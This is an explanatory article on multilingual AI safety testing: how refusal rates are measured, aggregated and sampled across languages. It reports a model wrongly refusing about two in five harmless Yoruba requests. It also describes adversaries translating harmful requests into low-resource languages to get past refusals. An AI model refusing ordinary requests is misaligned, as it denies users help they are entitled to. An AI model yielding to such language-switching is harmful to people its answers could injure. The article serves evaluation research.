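# What AI safety tests in some languages show about the languages never tested

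## How multilingual safety tests work and what they leave out

A multilingual safety test measures how often a language model refuses harmful requests in each of several languages. Researchers test more than one language because a model may refuse a request in English but answer it in Swahili. The tested sample is the set of languages in which someone has measured a model's safety. Most models also work, more or less well, in many untested languages, where nobody has measured their safety. Anyone who calls a model safe for its users worldwide is therefore generalizing from the tested sample to the untested languages, usually without explaining the reasoning.

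### Where refusals come from

A model learns languages and learns to refuse requests at different stages of training. In pretraining, it learns to predict the next piece of text in an enormous body of writing, much of it from the web, and so learns whatever languages that writing contains. After pretraining, it has no consistent habit of refusing requests. Developers then train it further on a far smaller set of examples. In instruction tuning, the examples are requests paired with good responses, some of which are refusals. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare alternative responses, and the model is rewarded for producing the kind they prefer. In constitutional AI, a model does much of that comparing, using a written list of principles.

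This second stage happens mostly in English, according to Mustafa and Wu's review of published test sets, *Evaluating Multilingual Safety Benchmarks for Low-Resource Languages in the Majority World* (2026). The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, reports in its brief *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026) that safety training rarely takes place outside English, and that where it does, it reaches only a handful of languages with plenty of data. (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.)

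A model can learn enough Khmer in pretraining to hold a conversation without ever being trained on a refusal in Khmer. Even supposedly English text collections contain stray passages in other languages, and this "contamination" can help abilities transfer from one language to another. *The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research* (Yong, Ermis and colleagues, 2025) uses this point to argue against the common practice of testing safety only in the languages that a developer chose for later training. Its example is Llama 3, whose makers published red-teaming results (results of deliberate attempts to provoke harmful answers) for eight languages. Others have since adapted the model to Indonesian, which was not among the eight.

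Refusal trained in one language may also carry over to another. This carrying over of trained behaviour is called cross-lingual transfer, and testers have to measure how far it goes.

### A test from start to finish

Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026) ran a typical multilingual safety test in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*. They took harmful English requests from existing test sets and harmless ones from a general collection of instructions, then used Google Translate to translate them into 22 other languages. To check the translations, they translated them back into English and measured how close in meaning they were to the originals. This catches gross errors, but they acknowledge that it does not establish that the wording is natural or that the request would seem equally harmful in another culture.

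Three openly available models, Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B, then received 572 harmful and 500 harmless requests in each language. A fourth model, GPT-4o-mini, labelled each response as a refusal or not. The researchers checked 600 of these labels by hand, all from low-resource languages, and agreed with 92.5% of them. GPT-4o-mini more often mislabelled a non-refusal as a refusal than the reverse, so the true refusal rates were probably somewhat lower than the published ones. The three tested models are small and date from 2024, so their figures illustrate the method better than they describe current products.

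The refusal rate is the share of harmful requests that the model declines, and the compliance rate is the share it answers. When each response is labeled as either a refusal or an answer, the two rates add up to 100%. Qwen refused 89.5% of the harmful requests in English, about 512 of the 572, so its compliance rate was 10.5%. In Hindi it refused 66.3%, so its compliance rate was 33.7%. Every language receives the same requests, so a different mix of topics cannot explain the gap. *SomaliBench Eval* (2026) also pairs requests across languages but on a much smaller scale, with 100 English requests in seven categories of harm and a Somali counterpart for each.

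Such a test covers only the model. A commercial product may add a separate filter that screens inputs and outputs. The Frontier Model Forum recommends testing the model and the filter separately, because otherwise testers can't tell which one failed in a given language.

### Why one refusal rate is not enough

Aziz and colleagues sent Qwen both harmful and harmless requests. In Yoruba, Qwen refused 43.5% of the harmful requests and 39.8% of the harmless ones, so it turned away about two in five almost regardless of what they asked for. In Sinhala, it refused 41.4% of the harmful requests but only 11.6% of the harmless ones. The gap between the two rates is 3.7 percentage points in Yoruba and 29.8 in Sinhala. In English, Qwen refused just 0.4% of harmless requests. If the test had included only harmful requests, Yoruba would have looked slightly safer than Sinhala, and the results would not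 have shown that Qwen's refusals in Yoruba barely depend on harm or that Yoruba speakers are often refused when they ask ordinary questions.

Few test sets allow this comparison. Mustafa and Wu reviewed 27 safety benchmarks (standard sets of test items). Five systematically measure wrongful refusals or the flagging of harmless text, and seven do not cover these errors at all.

The compliance rate in a test like this one measures how often the model did not refuse, so it cannot be read as a rate of harm. A muddled or irrelevant reply in Amharic counts as compliance, just as a fluent one does. Such replies are a real possibility in the languages where compliance tends to be high. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues, 2026), a systematic review of 50 studies, cites evidence that models follow instructions of any kind less reliably in languages with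 fewer resources. For the gravest risks, the Frontier Model Forum wants evaluators to measure uplift, meaning how much further the model takes a user than that person could have got without it. Measuring uplift costs much more than measuring compliance because it requires experts in the subject and a baseline of what the user could find elsewhere in the same language.

### Placing a language: tier, script and family

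Applying test results from some languages to others requires a way to judge which languages are alike. The most common way is to group them by resource tier, meaning how much digital text or data exists in each language. In *The State and Fate of Linguistic Diversity and Inclusion*, Joshi, Santy and colleagues (2020) sorted roughly 2,500 languages into six classes by counting Wikipedia pages for plain text and datasets in two large catalogues for labelled data. Labelled data is text or speech that people have annotated so that systems can learn from it.

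| Class | What exists in the language | Examples | Languages | Speakers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Virtually no text or labelled data | Dahalo, Warlpiri | 2,191 | 1.0 billion |
| 1 | Some text, almost no labelled data | Fijian, Navajo | 222 | 1.0 billion |
| 2 | A small set of labelled datasets | Zulu, Irish | 19 | 0.3 billion |
| 3 | A strong web presence, too little labelled data | Indonesian, Hebrew | about 28 | 1.1 billion |
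| 4 | A great deal of text, less labelled data than class 5 | Russian, Korean | 18 | 1.6 billion |
| 5 | A great deal of both | English, Spanish | 7 | 2.5 billion |

The counts are from 2020 and some languages will have moved since.

Developers seldom publish the mixture of languages they trained on, so safety researchers often use a simpler measure, a language's share of Common Crawl. This is a public archive of web pages that many developers draw on for pretraining. Aziz and colleagues call a language high-resource if it makes up more than 1% of the archive, medium-resource between 0.1% and 1%, and low-resource below 0.1%. Other studies use different thresholds, and the schemes do not always agree. Korean, for example, is in Joshi's second-highest class but is only medium-resource under Aziz and colleagues' scheme.

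The lowest tier, "below 0.1%", also has no lower limit. It includes Swahili, which has newspapers and broadcasters, as well as languages with hardly any web pages. Thom Vaughan, an engineer at the Common Crawl Foundation, says the archive's language detector can identify 160 languages, so most of the world's languages have no measured share.

Languages in the same tier can also differ in family and script. A language family is a set of languages that descend from a common ancestor and often share vocabulary and grammar. A script is a writing system. It matters because models process text in small written pieces, and two related languages in different scripts may have few pieces in common.

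Amharic, a language of Ethiopia, shows that tier, family and script can each group a language with different ones. By the Common Crawl cut-offs, it is in the low tier with languages such as Khmer and Yoruba, to which it is not related. It belongs to Joshi's class 2. It is in the Semitic branch of the Afro-Asiatic family, along with Arabic and Hebrew, which are in the medium tier. None of the other 22 languages in Aziz and colleagues' test uses its script, Ethiopic.

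### How much has been tested

People speak more than 7,000 languages, and most safety benchmarks cover between 10 and 20 of them, by the Frontier Model Forum's count. *BabelSafe* (2026), which introduces its own benchmark, lists nine languages in Nemotron's safety dataset, ten in XSafety, ten in MultiJail (English and nine translations), 17 in PolyGuardPrompts, and 28 in RTP-LX, which is unusually broad. Even 28 languages are only about 0.4% of the total. The gap is smaller when measured by speakers, since the 25 languages in Joshi's two highest classes account for more than half of all the speakers in the table above.

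The benchmarks also tend to cover the same languages. Only seven of the 27 that Mustafa and Wu examined focus on low-resource languages, and Central Asia, the Indigenous languages of the Americas and much of sub-Saharan Africa are almost absent. Eighteen of the 27 test only the standard written form of a language, leaving out dialects and the mixing of languages within a sentence, which is everyday usage in Singapore and much of India. Most of the material is first written in English, so the benchmarks miss harms that have no English counterpart. Mustafa and Wu give the example of IndoSafety, an Indonesian benchmark whose developers had to add seven categories of their own, including regional separatism.

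Published safety research also focuses mostly on English. Yong and colleagues collected nearly 300 papers from 2020 to 2024, all from conferences and workshops of the Association for Computational Linguistics and all with "safe" or "safety" in the abstract, and excluded 28% as unrelated. Of the remaining papers from 2020, six dealt with English alone and one with any other language. By 2024 the figures were 118 and 35. Yong and colleagues describe this as a widening gap. It did widen in absolute numbers, but the share of papers that went beyond English hardly changed between 2023 and 2024, from 24% to 23%. Chinese, the second most studied language, appeared in roughly a tenth as many papers as English. Of the English-only papers, 50.6% never mention which language they studied.

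Developers' own documents had a similar gap. Yong and colleagues found published technical reports for 24 of the top-ranked chatbots of the time. Twenty of those models offered broad multilingual support, but only five of the reports described safety training and red-teaming in several languages.

### The inference and its premises

Set out in full, the step from tested to untested languages looks like this:

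1. The tested sample includes the relevant kinds of language, so that every kind in which people use the model has at least some members in it.
2. The scores are comparable: a refusal rate of 80% reflects the same degree of safety in every language.
3. Within each kind, the untested languages resemble the tested ones in how the model treats harmful requests.

The rates in the tested languages are a fair guide to the rest if all three conditions hold, but not if any one of them fails.

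The coverage figures already cast doubt on the first premise, at least for the lowest tiers. Joshi and colleagues compared the grammar of languages in different classes, using a database of structural features such as the order of verb and object. Of the 1,139 values that these features can take, 549 occur in classes 0 to 2 but not in classes 3 to 5, so a sample drawn only from the three upper classes would miss nearly half of these values. Such a sample is not structurally representative, but it may still support conclusions about refusal in other languages, since nobody has shown that these features affect refusal.

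Translation quality and the judge's accuracy both vary by language, and either can change a score even when the model's behaviour stays the same.

The third premise is the hardest to check, because checking it means testing the untested languages. An approximate check is to treat a tested language as untested and guess its result from the others. In Aziz and colleagues' results for Gemma, Arabic and Hebrew, which are related to Amharic, both have a harmful refusal rate of 93.5%, while the other five languages in Amharic's tier average 69.8%. Amharic's actual rate is 72.7%, much closer to the tier average. For Qwen, a guess based on Arabic and Hebrew would fall between 70% and 83%, and one based on the other low-tier languages would be about 34%. The actual rate is 4.4%. Tier is again the better guide, but it overestimates the refusal rate by almost 30 points, which would make Qwen look safer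 in Amharic than it is.

Amharic is also a fairly favourable case, because it was included in the test. A team that relies on machine translation can test only languages that its translation system supports and its judge can read. The languages excluded this way tend to be those with the least text. In Aziz and colleagues' data, the average refusal rate for harmful prompts across the three models was 87.9% in the high tier, 78.9% in the medium tier and 43.9% in the low tier. These figures provide no evidence that the decline stops at the limit of what Google Translate supports.

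## Average language, average speaker or worst language

In Aziz and colleagues' test, Qwen refused most harmful requests in English but very few in Amharic. Anyone who wants to sum up such a model in one figure has to choose a target quantity, which is the exact number that their claim is about. The target quantity covers every language in which people use the model, including untested ones, so it has a true value even though nobody has measured all of it. People who agree on every test result can still disagree about how safe a model is across languages, because they have different target quantities in mind.

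### Three figures for one model

Let $c_l$ be the model's compliance rate in language $l$, $n_l$ the number of people who speak that language, and $L$ the number of languages. The unweighted mean adds up the rates and divides by the number of languages:

$$\text{unweighted mean} = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{l} c_l$$

This is the rate to expect in a language drawn at random. The speaker-weighted mean counts each language in proportion to its speakers, and is the rate to expect in the language of a speaker drawn at random:

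$$\text{speaker-weighted mean} = \frac{\sum_{l} n_l\, c_l}{\sum_{l} n_l}$$

The maximum is the rate in the worst language:

$$\text{maximum} = \max_{l}\, c_l$$

Suppose a model works in 100 languages, which fall into three groups by size. The last two columns show how many percentage points each group adds to the two means.

| Languages | Share of speakers | Compliance rate | Adds to unweighted mean | Adds to speaker-weighted mean |
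|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 large | 90% | 2% | 0.2 | 1.8 |
| 40 medium | 9% | 10% | 4.0 | 0.9 |
| 50 small | 1% | 80% | 40.0 | 0.8 |
| All 100 | 100% | highest: 80% | **44.2%** | **3.5%** |

The model complies with 3.5% of harmful requests for the average speaker, 44.2% in the average language and 80% in the worst language. The two averages differ because the model's refusals have collapsed in half of its languages, but only 1% of speakers use those languages.

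Researchers mostly publish an unweighted mean over the languages they happened to test. Choudhury and Deshpande (2021), in *How Linguistically Fair Are Multilingual Pre-Trained Language Models?*, studied how researchers choose between multilingual models. When no model was best in every language, researchers usually compared plain averages without explaining why they counted languages equally. Choudhury and Deshpande found no paper that used a weighted average, presumably because weights are hard to determine and justify.

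They were writing about accuracy on language tasks, but safety benchmarks pool results the same way. *AIR-BENCH Live* (2026) compares each model's safety score on 670 English prompts with its score on 2,680 prompts in four languages (higher is safer). Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.65 in English and 0.53 overall. If English supplied a quarter of the prompts, as the totals suggest, the other three languages average about 0.49. The pooled score would be the same whether all three were close to that average or two matched English and the third scored only 0.17.

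For the best models in that comparison, the choice of summary hardly matters. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 both have a pooled score of 1.00. Even if rounding hid a loss of 0.005 and all of it fell in one language, that language would still score 0.98. This applies only to the four languages tested.

### Moving between speakers and languages

The two means are the ends of a scale. Blasi, Anastasopoulos and Neubig (2021), in *Systematic Inequalities in Language Technology Performance across the World's Languages*, give each language a weight that depends on an exponent, τ (tau):

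$$w_l = \frac{n_l^{\tau}}{\sum_{k} n_k^{\tau}}$$

With τ = 1, each language's weight is proportional to its number of speakers. With τ = 0, every language gets the same weight. Values in between give larger languages more weight, but less than in proportion to their speakers. At τ = 0.5, a language with 100 times as many speakers as another gets ten times its weight. In the 100-language example, if speakers are spread evenly within each group, τ = 0.5 gives the large, medium and small groups 53.5%, 33.9% and 12.6% of the weight. The average compliance rate is then about 14.5%.

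Blasi and colleagues used these weights to average the usefulness of language technology, which they measured as a system's performance relative to the best possible. The same weights can be used to average compliance rates, except that a lower average is then better. Blasi and colleagues also identified which languages a developer should improve first to raise global average usefulness the most. With speaker weights, these are populous languages such as Mandarin, Hindi and Spanish. With intermediate weights, they are languages that are both populous and badly served, including Amharic, Bengali and Yoruba. As τ approaches zero, they become the languages of small communities, such as North Sami and Warlpiri.

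The right value of τ depends on a judgment about what matters, so no calculation can settle it. *GlobalBench* (2023), a project that tracks language technology in 190 languages, avoids the choice by publishing the averages for τ = 1 and τ = 0. It also reports the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality from economics, to show how evenly performance is spread. A safety tester could do the same with almost no extra work, because both averages use the same test results.

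An average over all languages also needs a rule for the untested ones. Blasi and colleagues in effect counted a language without published results as unserved. Benchmarks for one task, judging whether one sentence follows from another, covered only 15 languages, so the task's average was very low when every language had equal weight. A safety tester who followed this rule would count every untested language as one in which the model always complies with harmful requests. Leaving untested languages out of the average, as most safety benchmarks do, gives the same figure as assuming they match the average of the tested ones.

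### Ordinary users and small communities

The main argument for weighting by speakers is that most people write to a chatbot in a language they know, rather than choosing one to defeat a safeguard. If speakers of every language send harmful requests equally often, the speaker-weighted mean is the share of all harmful requests that get harmful answers. In the example, a million harmful requests would produce 35,000 harmful answers, 8,000 of them in the fifty small languages.

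Another argument for weighting by speakers is that the weights don't depend on where one language ends and the next begins. In *An Axiomatic Theory of Provably-Fair Welfare-Centric Machine Learning*, Cousins (2021) develops measures of "malfare", the overall harm to a population made up of several groups. He points out that if the weights reflect population size, splitting a group into subgroups with the same risk leaves the result unchanged. But the unweighted mean would rise from 44.2% to 56.1% if a catalogue split each of the fifty small languages in the example into two, although no speaker would get a different answer. Catalogues do differ, and Blasi and colleagues put the number of languages at about 6,500 rather than more than 7,000.

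Splitting a language into varieties can also matter when weighting by speakers, if the model treats those varieties differently. Blasi and colleagues assume that everyone who speaks a language can use its standard form, which they admit is an oversimplification. In one of their datasets, question-answering systems were about 10% less useful to speakers of Coastal Swahili in Tanzania than to Swahili speakers in Kenya.

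The objection to weighting languages by speakers is that small communities barely affect the result. Cutting compliance with harmful requests from 2% to 1% in the ten large languages would lower the speaker-weighted mean by 0.9 points, while eliminating it in all fifty small languages would lower the mean by 0.8. A developer who wanted only to reduce this number would therefore work on the ten languages where the model already refuses 98% of harmful requests and neglect the fifty where safety has collapsed. If the 100 languages had five billion speakers between them, those fifty would have 50 million.

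Equal weights prevent this. Choudhury and Deshpande connect them to the view that every language has a claim to working technology, however many people speak it. On this view, a developer treats the language itself fairly or unfairly, whereas speaker weights treat a language as a group of individuals. Equal weights also make scientific sense when a researcher wants to know how well refusal carries over from English to a typical language, because the researcher is studying languages and the number of speakers is irrelevant.

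### The worst language and the adversary

Choudhury and Deshpande favour a different standard, based on the political philosopher John Rawls's idea of judging an arrangement by how it treats the worst-off. Applied to models, it means choosing the one with the highest accuracy in its worst language. They used this standard to recalculate published results. In a test of labelling words as nouns, verbs and so on, XLM-R averaged 72.6 and MMTE averaged 72.3, but in their worst languages XLM-R scored 15.9 and MMTE scored 43.1. MMTE would therefore be chosen under this standard, despite its slightly lower average.

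Since compliance with harmful requests is bad, the criterion here selects the model with the lowest maximum compliance across languages. If two models tie, Choudhury and Deshpande compare their second-worst languages, then their third-worst, and so on. They call the approach "prioritarian" as well as Rawlsian, but *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) separates the two ideas. A prioritarian gives the worst-off group extra weight but still counts everyone else.

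The maximum also has a justification that doesn't rely on fairness. A weighted average of the compliance rates can't exceed the highest rate, and it equals that rate when all the weight is on the worst language. Someone who doesn't know the right weights and wants an upper limit that holds for any weights therefore has to use the maximum. Choudhury and Deshpande make this argument because the mix of languages and tasks can change after a model's release.

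An adversary can bring about that extreme case deliberately. With a translator, a person who speaks only English can send requests in any language the translator covers and read the answers in English, so it makes no difference how many people speak that language. For this reason, the Frontier Model Forum recommends covering more languages in adversarial testing than in other tests, including languages with little ordinary use. In the 100-language example, the compliance rate is 3.5% for the average speaker and 80% for an adversary who knows which language is worst.

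That 80% may be of little use to an adversary, however. The translator may not support the language, or may garble the request. The model may also write the language so badly that its replies are useless. According to *Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure* (2026), safety failures are often confused with basic grammatical ones in tests with open-ended answers, in languages absent from a model's training. A better measure of adversarial risk is the highest rate among languages in which the answers are still useful after translation. If the model in the example can't write coherently in any of the fifty small languages, that rate is 10%. A later version that writes those languages well and refuses no more often could raise it to 80%.

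The maximum also depends on the number of languages counted. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) shows that, for individual prompts, if each has a probability $p$ of staying below some danger threshold, the probability that at least one of $n$ exceeds it is $1 - p^n$. If each language independently had a 1% chance of collapse, the chance of at least one collapse would be about 10% among ten languages and 63% among a hundred. These figures are rough because related languages probably don't fail independently, but a developer that supports more languages will still tend to have a worse maximum, even if its model is no less safe in any of them. The maximum can also stay the same when most languages improve. If the developer repaired 49 of the fifty small languages, the maximum would still be 80%.

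Even the highest rate in any single language understates the risk from an adversary who can try each request in several languages. If a model answers 30 of 100 harmful requests in one language and a different 30 in another, the highest rate is 30%, but someone who tries both languages gets 60 answers. The share of requests that the model answers in at least one language accounts for this.

The gap between this share and the maximum may be large. *IndicSafe* (Pattnayak and Chowdhuri, 2026) tested ten models on 6,000 prompts in 12 Indic languages and reported that safety judgments agreed across languages only 12.8% of the time. Some of the disagreement may come from translation or inconsistent judging. The prompts cover subjects such as caste, religion and health, so the figure may not apply to requests for technical help with an attack.

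### A high quantile as a compromise

A high quantile is less sensitive than the maximum to one extreme language. The 95% quantile over languages is the lowest rate that at least 95% of the languages do not exceed. A few languages can exceed it, so a single faulty test set can't determine the result, and adding more languages of the same kinds doesn't automatically raise it. Choudhury and Deshpande advise examining languages with remarkably high or low scores, and deciding whether their test sets are reliable, before applying any criterion of fairness.

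Anyone who reports a quantile still has to choose whether to count languages or speakers, and the results can be very different. In the example, the 95% quantile over languages is 80%, since half of the languages have that rate. The 95% quantile over speakers is 10%, since 99% of speakers use a language with a rate of 10% or less.

The same information can also give the share of languages, or of speakers, above a fixed compliance threshold. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) has a comparable measure for prompts, the fraction that produce a given behaviour with more than a chosen probability. In the example, 50% of languages and 1% of speakers are above a threshold of 50% compliance. This measure may be the easiest to explain to someone outside the field.

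Against an adversary, a quantile offers limited reassurance. Five per cent of 7,000 languages is 350, and the adversary needs only one of them.

Cousins's malfare measures provide another compromise, the power mean, which raises each rate to a power $p$ before averaging and then takes the $p$-th root:

$$M_p = \left(\sum_{l} w_l\, c_l^{\,p}\right)^{1/p}$$

The power mean equals the ordinary weighted average at $p = 1$ and approaches the maximum as $p$ grows. With speaker weights, the example gives 3.5% at $p = 1$, 8.8% at $p = 2$ and about 50% at $p = 10$. Unlike a quantile, the power mean responds to every language, including the worst. Its drawback is that few readers would know what a power mean of 8.8% means for speakers. *To Pool or Not To Pool* (2024) describes choosing such a function as equivalent to choosing a concept of fairness, and the same is true of choosing $p$.

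### Speakers or actual users

Speaker counts don't reliably show who is exposed to a model, because many speakers never use one and many others write to it in a second language. *How Early Adopters Used Generative AI Worldwide* (Daepp and Slaughter, 2026) analysed conversations that 54,841 people had with Microsoft's Copilot chatbot between April and September 2024. In Asia, Oceania and Africa, the share of users who wrote mainly in English tended to exceed the estimated share of the population that knows English. African languages were almost absent from the conversations.

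Other collections of conversations are also split very unevenly between languages, though in different ways. Of the 142,808 conversations from five platforms in *ShareChat* (2025), 61.8% are in English and 18.0% in Japanese, and no other language reaches 3%. *Whose Facts Count?* (2026) examined 600 conversations from another public collection and found that 76.3% were in English, while English accounts for an estimated 25.9% of internet users. Hindi, Arabic and Indonesian had one conversation each.

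Weighting by usage would make small languages count for even less. If the ten large languages in the example had 98.9% of the conversations, the forty medium ones 1% and the fifty small ones 0.1%, average compliance would fall from 3.5% to about 2.2%.

Usage also varies with how well the model works. Daepp and Slaughter compared each language's usage with models' scores in it on a test of knowledge and reasoning. Below a score of about 65, languages other than English, even Arabic, generally had less than a hundredth of English's usage. Above that score, usage tended to rise. Their data can't show that poor performance kept people away, but if it did, weighting languages by usage would give the least weight to those in which models perform worst. The weights would also go out of date whenever a new model attracted new users. The Copilot data are from 2024, cover only people who had at least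 five conversations, and include at most 250 users per country, so they don't represent current or overall use.

Actual usage is the better basis for estimating how much harm a model is doing now. For a decision about a release that people may use for years, speaker counts, perhaps limited to people with internet access, are safer because they include people who may start using the model later.

People also change language with the subject, so one set of usage weights may not suit every harm. In a survey of Italian users, *Generative AI Practices, Literacy, and Divides* (2025), 95% said they used Italian with chatbots and 52% said English. They often preferred English for work and Italian for personal matters. *Beyond Bilingual* (2026) found a similar shift among speakers of Papiamentu, a Caribbean creole. Among 18 participants using a GPT chatbot, the share of messages in Dutch or English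 fell from 91.9% in a conversation about university to 71.9% in one about culture. Another 24 participants, who used a Llama model, showed no clear change. If people generally return to their first language for personal matters, an average for self-harm should give those languages more weight than an average for malicious code.

### Which harms call for which figure

Some harms fall on the person asking, such as encouragement of self-harm or dangerous medical advice. For these, the number of people affected matters, and a mean weighted by usage or number of speakers estimates it. But good protection for Spanish speakers does not help a Yoruba speaker in a crisis, so a developer should also set a limit on compliance in each language, or at least report a high quantile of compliance across languages.

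One user who gets a model's help with biological weapons or serious cyberattacks could injure many people who never used the model. For these requests, the relevant figure is the highest rate of harmful answers in any language where the answers are useful, or the share of requests answered in at least one such language. Even a very low average would be a poor measure of the danger, because the people most likely to cause the harm have a reason to look for the language with the weakest safeguards.

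Fraud, harassment and propaganda fall between these cases. Someone who wants to deceive Amharic speakers needs convincing Amharic text, but can ask for it in English or have an English answer translated. A test of this risk has to vary the language of the request and the language of the requested text separately. Researchers should group the results by targeted community, because an average over the world's speakers would give almost no weight to a campaign against a small community.

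## Choosing which languages to test

No team can test a model in every language, and how a team picks its languages limits what it can conclude about the rest. Linguistic typologists, who study how languages differ in structure, faced this problem long before language models existed. They want to make general statements about human language but can examine only a fraction of the world's grammars. They call all the languages a claim covers the "universe" and the part of it they have access to the "frame", from which they take their sample.

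In safety testing, the universe is every language in which people can use the model. The frame, the set of languages testers can choose from, is much smaller because they need a translation of each request and a judge who can read the answers. A well-chosen sample can represent the languages in the frame, but no method of choosing it can make up for the languages outside the frame.

### Probability, variety and convenience samples

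Typologists test statistical tendencies with a probability sample, a set of languages that are as independent of each other as possible, both in ancestry and in contact between their speakers. Swedish, Danish and Norwegian resemble each other largely because they descend from one language, so a researcher who counts them as three separate pieces of evidence will be too confident. Miestamo, Bakker and Arppe (2016) explain in *Sampling for variety* that a larger sample represents the world's languages better but also contains more related languages. They cite a recommendation of around a hundred languages as a compromise.

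Survey statisticians call a sample a probability sample only if every member of the frame has a known chance of selection, which lets them calculate a margin of error. A typologist's probability sample need not meet that condition.

A variety sample is chosen to include as many different kinds of language as possible, even the rarest. It supports claims about what can happen, for example that a model refuses far less often in some kinds of language. It's a poor basis for an average because it overrepresents unusual languages.

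A convenience sample contains whatever languages the researcher has data for. In *Large Linguistic Areas and Language Sampling*, Dryer imagines one with 40 languages, 20 of which use subject-object-verb order. That order is the most common in the sample, but he argues that this doesn't show that human languages prefer it, since the pattern may be a coincidence of the sample. A convenience sample of safety results has the same weakness. It can still disprove the claim that a model refuses reliably in every language, because one language in which its refusals collapse is a counterexample.

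Typologists now worry less about choosing languages that are independent of one another. According to *Phenomenon-Based Language Sampling* (Miestamo 2025), they can use larger datasets and correct for relatedness with statistical models, which has made probability sampling "more or less obsolete" in typology. Safety testers have far less data for such corrections because they test only ten or twenty languages, so their choice of languages matters more.

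### What "typologically diverse" has meant in practice

Researchers in natural language processing (NLP) often defend their choice of languages by calling it "typologically diverse". Ploeger, Poelman and colleagues (2024), in *What is "Typological Diversity" in NLP?*, searched for papers with phrases like this in the title or abstract. They found 194, of which 110 described the languages they used this way. Four of those 110 did not specify their languages. The others used between 2 and 90, with a median of 11. English appeared in 63 papers, German in 60, Russian in 58 and Finnish in 57, while no language of the Americas appeared in more than ten.

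Many of the papers gave no reason for calling their languages diverse. Some counted language families, and most of the rest described the diversity of their languages only after choosing them. One "diverse" set consisted of English, French and Spanish. More languages did not always mean more diversity. The question-answering dataset MKQA covers 25 languages, but on average they differ from each other only about as much as those in a typical paper, partly because they include close relatives such as English, German and Dutch.

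An unbalanced choice of languages can also distort the average score. Ploeger and colleagues grouped the languages of the popular benchmark XTREME-R by whether their words mostly take prefixes or suffixes. Most were strongly suffixing and none was strongly prefixing. On a task of matching sentences with their translations, the model XLM-R averaged 77.3 when each language counted equally but 64.9 when each group did. The lower figure is fragile because two of the groups contained only one language each, and in a few other comparisons weighting the groups equally slightly raised the average.

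### Choosing languages by grammatical distance

The same group proposed a remedy in *A Principled Framework for Evaluating on Typologically Diverse Languages* (Ploeger, Poelman and colleagues, 2026). They measure how much languages differ in grammar, then select a set of languages that differ widely from one another.

Their data come from Grambank, a database of 195 grammatical features in 2,467 language varieties. Most features are yes-or-no questions, such as whether a language has articles. Six questions about word order have several possible answers, and the researchers split these into yes-or-no features, bringing the total to 209. They drop any language missing more than a quarter of its values.

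They choose languages by grammar instead of family because related languages can differ a lot and unrelated ones can be similar. For 32% of the languages in Grambank, the language with the most similar grammar belongs to another family. Typologists usually avoid choosing languages by their grammatical features because they would be selecting on what they want to study. Model testers study performance, so they don't have this problem.

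The distance between languages $l$ and $m$ depends on the set $S$ of features known for both:

$$d(l,m)=\sqrt{\frac{209}{|S|}\sum_{f\in S}\left(x_{l,f}-x_{m,f}\right)^2}$$

Each $x$ is 0 or 1, so the sum is the number of known features on which the two languages differ. The fraction in front scales this sum up to allow for missing values. If 160 features are known for both languages and they differ on 40, the distance is $\sqrt{(209/160)\times 40}$, or about 7.2.

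Finding the best possible set of languages would take far too long, so Ploeger and colleagues build the set one language at a time. Their two algorithms, MaxSum and MaxMin, both start with the language that has the largest total distance from all the others, then add the one farthest from it. After that, MaxSum each time adds the language with the largest total distance from those already chosen, which favours extremes. MaxMin adds the language whose nearest chosen neighbour is farthest away, which spreads the sample out.

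Suppose the first two languages chosen, A and B, are 10 units apart. Candidate C is 9.5 units from A and 1 from B, and candidate D is 5 from each. MaxSum selects C because its distances add up to 10.5, compared with 10 for D. MaxMin selects D because the nearest chosen language is 5 units away, compared with 1 for C.

Ploeger and colleagues compared these algorithms with several simpler methods. One draws languages at random, another draws them at random from different families, and a third does the same from different genera. A genus is a branch of a family no more than about 4,000 years old, such as Germanic or Slavic. The convenience method takes the languages that appear most often in papers claiming typological diversity. In the table, two models sort Bible verses in 1,506 languages into six topics, and a third translates into English from languages in Latin script. A good sample of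 20 languages should have an average score close to the average for all languages.

| Choice of 20 languages | Average distance, rescaled | Topic accuracy, mBERT | Topic accuracy, XLM-R large | Translation score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convenience | 0.72 | 39.7% | 59.7% | 46.6 |
| Random by genus, mean of 10 draws | 0.76 | 13.5% | 10.3% | 33.0 |
| MaxSum | 0.86 | 12.7% | 5.9% | 30.1 |
| MaxMin | 0.84 | 13.7% | 13.6% | 31.5 |
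| All languages | – | 13.7% | 10.1% | 32.7 |

The convenience sample badly overstates average accuracy. For XLM-R large, its estimate is nearly six times the true average. This is partly because familiar languages are more likely to be in the models' training data, but convenience samples also inflated scores when the researchers sampled only from languages the models had seen in pretraining.

MaxMin's advantage over random choice by genus is much less clear. MaxMin produces more varied samples, but its averages are not consistently closer to the true ones. The genus figures are means of ten draws, and single draws for XLM-R large typically missed the true average by about three points, much as MaxMin did. Topic sorting is also an easy test for a sampling method. Guessing among six topics would be right about 17% of the time, so the models had no useful skill in most of the languages, and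 almost any sample with enough unfamiliar languages would show that.

MaxSum gives the lowest figure in each of these comparisons, and Ploeger and colleagues recommend it for worst-case estimates. It would give a worst-case estimate of safety only if the model also refused less often in languages with unusual grammar.

Distances between languages are also least certain for the languages testers know least about. URIEL+, a resource that combines several databases, covers 4,555 languages and 800 features, but 87% of the values are missing. *Typological Feature Prediction with Large Language Models* (Wang, Ng and colleagues, 2026) reports that the gaps are worst for low-resource languages. The distances also depend on which features are used. *Less is More* (Ng, Hoang and Lee, 2025) compared URIEL+ distances with an independent measure of similarity for 28 pairs of languages. The correlation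 was 0.26 with all 800 features and 0.36 with a selection of 300, and neither was statistically significant.

### Grammar may be the wrong kind of diversity

Nobody has shown that grammatical distance predicts refusal. The amount of text in a language is a more plausible influence, because it affects how well the model understands a request. A sample of languages can vary widely in grammar but little in the amount of text. For example, English, Arabic, Mandarin, Japanese, Korean, Thai, Turkish and Finnish belong to eight families and use six writing systems, but none of them is low-resource by the Common Crawl cut-offs. A study of refusal in 14 languages has a similar weakness, because few of them are low-resource.

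Such a sample would have missed most of the problem in Aziz and colleagues' test, because the models refused harmful requests far less often in the low tier than in the other two.

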